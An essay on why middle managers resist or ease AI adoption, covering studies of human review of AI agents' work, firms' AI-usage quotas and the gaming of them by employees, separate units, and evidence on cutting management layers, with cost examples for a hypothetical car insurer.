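With generative AI, users must often judge finished work instead of a score. Research from 2026 suggests that they then more often make the opposite mistake and accept work they should reject. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, because their checks were too general to expose them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of an agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

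The people in these small studies were users, not managers, but managers seem to have the same weakness. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July 2026 paper by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at BCG, who surveyed managers in HR and finance and ran a randomised experiment. They found that managers reviewed work less carefully when they thought of the AI as a colleague rather than as software.

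Agreement with the AI can also be falsely reassuring. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses what happens when people treat AI advice as independent of their own information when both draw on the same evidence. If an adjuster and the software each use the same accident report and arrive at $3,000, the adjuster may feel twice as sure, even though an error in the report would affect both estimates.

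In August 2024, 302 customer service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats. They could take over a chat at any time, and a monitoring program handed them chats that were going wrong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) matched these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

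| Who stepped in | Change in customer rating (out of 5) | Change in customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, on his or her own initiative | −0.52 | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Worker, after the program detected frustration | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
| Nobody | −0.86 | No clear change |

Workers did better when they trusted their own judgment than when they waited for the program to detect an unhappy customer. Alibaba paid them the same for a routine chat whether they or the AI finished it, so they had no financial reason to take work from the AI. But they chose which chats to take over, and customers who were already angry may have been harder to satisfy no matter when someone stepped in. The workers were also frontline staff, and the agent was a 2024 system. None of these studies of generative AI measures how often middle managers are right to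 block an agent.

### When a manager is right to hold out

Blocking a whole system is more serious than overruling it case by case, because executives can check a record of overrides against results but have nothing to compare if the system never starts. Delay is easiest to defend when it produces such a record. The head of claims could ask to run the software beside the adjusters for three months and compare both with the final repair bills. The 2026 experiments strengthen the case for this trial, because they suggest that having a person approve each estimate would not reliably catch the errors.

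The software would save the insurer $50 million a year, so delaying it for a three-month trial costs $12.5 million if it works. Suppose a faulty system would lose $100 million before anyone noticed, and the trial would certainly expose the fault. The trial is then worth its cost if the chance of a fault is above about 11%, because an 11% chance of avoiding a $100 million loss roughly offsets an 89% chance of losing $12.5 million in savings. The chance may be much lower for a well-tested product that other insurers already use, and the manager should then give way sooner. If the software passes the trial, the manager needs a new reason to ask for three more months.

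## What makes managers adopt, and does removing them help?

When executives know that an AI system works but a manager is still delaying its adoption, they have four main remedies. They can change what the manager is rewarded for, give the manager authority to reorganise the work, put the new system in a separate unit, or abolish the manager's job. New reward rules and management cuts attracted most of the attention in 2025 and 2026.

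### Rewards for using AI

In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture told its associate directors and senior managers that only regular users of its AI tools could expect promotion to leadership posts. It also began counting some senior employees' weekly log-ins, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Three executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times, the article's source, that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade than junior staff, which they blamed on discomfort with technology and attachment to old methods. But two people familiar with Accenture's policy called some of the tools "broken slop generators", and if they were right, it was sensible to avoid those tools.

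Other companies have similar rules. Burleigh (2026), in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*, reports that the accounting firm KPMG now grades employees on AI in annual reviews. At Ring, Amazon's home-security business, managers seeking promotion must show how AI helps them do more without adding staff. Burleigh gives no results for any of these rules. Accenture could measure the effect of its own rule by comparing the staff it exempted in 12 European countries with everyone else.

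AI use is easy to count, but employees can easily inflate the count. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked employees on leaderboards, according to Tom's Hardware. Some employees responded by running the company's AI on trivial tasks (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had said the figures would not affect performance reviews, but employees suspected managers were watching them anyway. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard for about 85,000 workers that recorded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker.

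Within months, the bills led executives to go from rewarding high AI use to restricting it. By June 2026, Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' use of AI, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Uber's limit was $1,500 per employee per month (Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Neither rewarding nor restricting use showed companies whether the work had improved.

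Much better evidence comes from a Chinese medical-device company where Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, could read every query employees sent to an AI assistant. In March 2025 the company opened the assistant to about 5,000 sales, research, technical and office staff, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send 200 queries a month and threatened to fine anyone who repeatedly fell short 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had tried the assistant, but many were plainly filling a quota. They rushed to send queries in the last days of the month, and 31% of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

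In July headquarters halved the target without first looking at what people were asking. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as an order and others as a suggestion, so 19 branches switched at once while 15 still enforced the old target in December. The researchers could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same months.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
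| Users who sent exactly the target number in a month | 12% | 11% |
| Users who went more than 10% over the target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeats or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, and 26 of those were repeats or off-task. Managers cut back more than other employees, so they had apparently been padding their totals too.

Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7% under the lower target. Saved time alone can hardly explain this, since even at five minutes a query, 29 queries take less than two and a half hours, about 1.5% of a working month. The month-end rush may have reduced sales by more than the lost time suggests if it kept salespeople from closing orders. The 7% estimate may also be too high, because it covers salespeople in only eight branches.

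Gong and colleagues compared a high target with a lower one, not with no target. Use rose so sharply after the first order that some pressure probably helped people start. A sensible company might therefore set a low target for a few months and then drop it.

A firm could also reward results. Omnisend, a marketing-software company with 250 employees, offers raises of 2% to 4% to people whose AI workflows save time or money, produce a tangible result and spread to colleagues, according to Fortune (2026). Requiring workflows to spread discourages secrecy. DORA, a research programme on software development, has heard of developers who hid their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead on leaderboards. Omnisend's managers decide who on their teams gets the raise, so the scheme makes them responsible for adoption. But because all employees are eligible, there is no comparison group to show whether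 it works.

None of these schemes would necessarily persuade the car insurer's head of claims to reorganise the department. A bonus for lowering the department's total cost would pay out only if the work changed, much as the bonus in the soccer-ball experiment went only to cutters who showed they could use the new die. The insurer would have to watch for new ways of cheating, such as skimping on fraud checks.

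### Authority to redesign the work

A manager who wants to use AI may lack the power to rearrange work around it. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, argues that companies fail when they add AI to an existing workflow instead of designing the workflow for it (Fortune, 2026). Accenture sells such redesigns, but older research supports her view. A 2002 study by Bresnahan and colleagues, cited in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026), found that investment in information technology was associated with larger productivity gains at firms that also reorganised, though better-run firms may simply invest and reorganise more.

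At the two consulting firms where checking AI's work overwhelmed managers, some teams coped better than others. According to the article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the leaders of those teams temporarily lowered targets for billable work, scheduled time for learning and gave credit in reviews for sharing what worked. Managers also found decisions easier when senior leaders joined working sessions and they no longer had to guess what the firm wanted. These are impressions from a few interviews, but the changes are easy to try.

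Examples of where AI is worthwhile can also change what people do, as the experiment with 515 start-ups showed. But a founder who learns something useful can act on it right away, whereas the insurer's head of claims would often need the heads of fraud and payments to agree. Examples would probably help the insurer less than they helped the start-ups if its managers lacked the authority to act on them.

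Authority may matter to managers for its own sake. Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School argue that AI can threaten people's sense of competence even when their jobs are safe (Dunham 2026, *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*). For example, a manager may keep the title but take part in decisions only when the system flags a problem. Such a manager may agree to everything and change nothing, which the professors call symbolic adoption. If they are right, guaranteeing pay would not win over every manager. The insurer might do better to let the head of claims decide which claims the software settles.

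### A separate unit

Christensen advised established firms to build a disruptive business outside the existing organisation. A small separate unit can get excited about small orders, and its managers have no old product to protect. His examples include Hewlett-Packard, which made ink-jet printers in a division that competed with the company's laser printers, and the subsidiary that saved the disk drive maker Quantum.

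In Igami's model of the disk drive industry, splitting up the established firms closed more than half of their gap with newcomers, which suggests that separation can have a large effect. But faster adoption is not always good for the owners. Suppose an insurer without competitors could buy software for $50 million a year that would raise its annual profit by $40 million before paying for the software. It should refuse. A separate unit that ignored the insurer's existing profit would buy the software anyway, leaving the owners $10 million a year worse off.

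In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. Among attempts where the new unit had its own structure but shared senior executives with the old business, over 90% succeeded. Teams that cut across existing departments, and teams that worked outside the organisation without support, all failed. Companies may have given this arrangement to their most promising projects, so it probably explains only part of their success. Clark Gilbert's research describes one newspaper that set up a separate online venture from the start and kept its lead, which is encouraging but thin evidence.

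Separation suits a new product better than a new way of doing existing work. The insurer could launch an app-only brand that settles claims with AI, but the brand would still need the insurer's licence, garages and accident records. If the brand attracted 20,000 customers and saved $50 a year on each, it would save $1 million a year. The same saving on each of the insurer's million existing policies would come to $50 million a year, but the insurer cannot bypass the head of claims to change how it handles them.

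### Cutting the layer

Gartner (2024) predicted in October 2024 that through 2026, a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle-management posts. If those organisations were of average size, over a tenth of all middle-management posts would disappear. No available count shows a fall that large. *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports that middle managers' share of the American labour force was still growing in May 2025, though that was long before Gartner's deadline.

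Smaller cuts are common. A Korn Ferry survey of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries found that 42% of companies had cut management posts in two years, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Компанії масово скорочують керівників через ШІ* (2026). Korn Ferry's figure for the previous year was about 41%, according to Goldman's *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (2026). Both figures include companies that removed a single supervisor, for any reason.

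Job adverts are weak evidence that firms are removing middle managers. American employers advertised 42% fewer middle-management jobs at the end of 2024 than at the start of 2022, according to the software vendor Firstup's *Vanishing Middle Management & the Communication Gaps They Leave Behind*. But early 2022 was a hiring boom, and American job openings of all kinds fell by about a third over the same period.

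Large companies have announced cuts too. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey, and Fast Company's *AI and the death (and rebirth) of middle management* adds Dell, Microsoft and Google. In August 2025 Google told employees that it had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier. Many of the former managers stayed at the company without a team, so not all of the reduction came from job cuts.

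AI was often not the main reason for removing managers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, is raising the number of employees per manager because he thinks middle managers can slow the company down (Allwork.Space (2025)). After Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, he told investors that the reason was the company's culture, and not really money or AI at that point. Chief executives have reasons to prefer such explanations, but the InternetUA report lists saving money and speeding up decisions as reasons alongside AI.

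*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) uses online CVs from 2016 to 2023 to infer how jobs rank at over 3,100 American listed companies. If employees often move from one job to another and seldom move back, the second job probably ranks higher. The average company had ten layers. Companies removed layers after adopting AI, as theory predicts if AI makes information easier to process.

Companies with more layers had higher overheads and less revenue per employee, but also higher profits and steadier share prices than others of similar size in the same industry. Ewens and Giroud warn that these are correlations, so they are not evidence that a company can raise its profits by adding or removing a layer. *Corporate Hierarchy*, another version of Ewens and Giroud (2025), reports that flatter companies coped better with the Covid shock, so the best structure may depend on how fast a market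 is changing.

### How many people one manager can supervise

Farach, an economist at Microsoft, offers a theory of how far flattening can go. In his model, supervising each worker takes a share *c* of a manager's time, and the largest possible team is 1/*c*. AI reduces that share according to

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + γ*K*).

Here *c*₀ is the share before AI, *K* is the amount of AI, γ is how effectively it saves supervision time, and *f* is the part that AI cannot remove, because some decisions still need a person.

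Suppose each adjuster takes five hours of a team leader's 40-hour week, four for routine supervision and one for difficult decisions. The team leader can manage eight adjusters. If AI halves the routine part, each adjuster takes three hours and the team can grow to 13. Even if AI removed all the routine supervision, the limit would be 40 adjusters. These numbers are illustrative, and Farach also assumes his values of *f* instead of measuring them.

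In the short run, AI can shrink the team a leader can manage. If leaders also have to check AI's work and each adjuster takes six hours of their time, the limit falls from eight adjusters to six. A model by Xu and colleagues, which Farach cites, predicts that teams will shrink before they grow. A company that cuts managers in anticipation of the later gains would therefore be short of them during the transition, when it needs them most.

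### The case for middle managers, and the case for fewer

Quy Huy, who later co-wrote the Nokia study, made the best-known defence of middle managers in *In Praise of Middle Managers* (2001). He argued that being close to the work gives them good ideas, and that they know whom to persuade, can calm anxious employees and keep the business running while it changes. He examined 117 projects at one telecommunications company. About 80% of those that senior executives proposed failed or fell short, while 80% of those that middle managers started succeeded.

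The comparison is somewhat biased in middle managers' favor, because executives probably took on harder projects and managers tend to propose only what they expect to achieve. But an executive planning to introduce AI against the managers' wishes should take the 80% failure rate seriously.

The best argument for fewer layers is that each one filters out ideas, and the losses compound. If every layer passes on one idea in four, only two or three ideas out of 40 get through two layers. Flat firms may also spread AI skills better. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) presents flat and lean firms as the drivers of AI's spread, since other companies learn from the employees they hire away from them. However, it measures flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of levels, so a firm with 10,000 employees and ten levels counts as flatter (1,000) than one with 100 employees and two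 levels (50). Firm size could therefore account for some of the effect.

Cuts also remove good managers along with obstructive ones. Mitchell Hoffman and Steven Tadelis (2021) found that employees at a large technology company were much less likely to leave managers with good people skills, although these managers' teams did not do consistently better on most other measures. In the Korn Ferry survey, 55% of managers reported exhaustion and 39% of employees said a shortage of managers had left them without direction. The survey cannot show how these people felt before the cuts. None of this evidence measures whether companies adopted AI faster after removing managers.

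### How threats create resistance

Plans to cut managers can create the resistance that executives cite as a reason for cutting them. In Merritt and colleagues' experiment, a warning about job losses was enough to put managers off AI. Narayandas told Dunham that chief executives cause paralysis when they announce AI plans and job cuts together. Executives may then take the slow progress as proof that the managers needed to be cut.

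For the insurer, such a threat would be a poor bargain. Dismissing five of its ten regional heads of claims, at $250,000 each, would save $1.25 million a year. The software would save $50 million a year, so if the threat delayed it by just over nine days, the insurer would lose as much as it saved on salaries in the first year. Promising all ten heads two years' pay if they lost their jobs because of the software would cost at most $5 million, which the software would save in about five weeks.

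Such a promise need not protect a manager who refuses to cooperate. If one of the ten regional heads still blocked the software after it passed a fair trial, the insurer could replace that person. The other nine would have less to fear from that dismissal than from a target for cutting managers.
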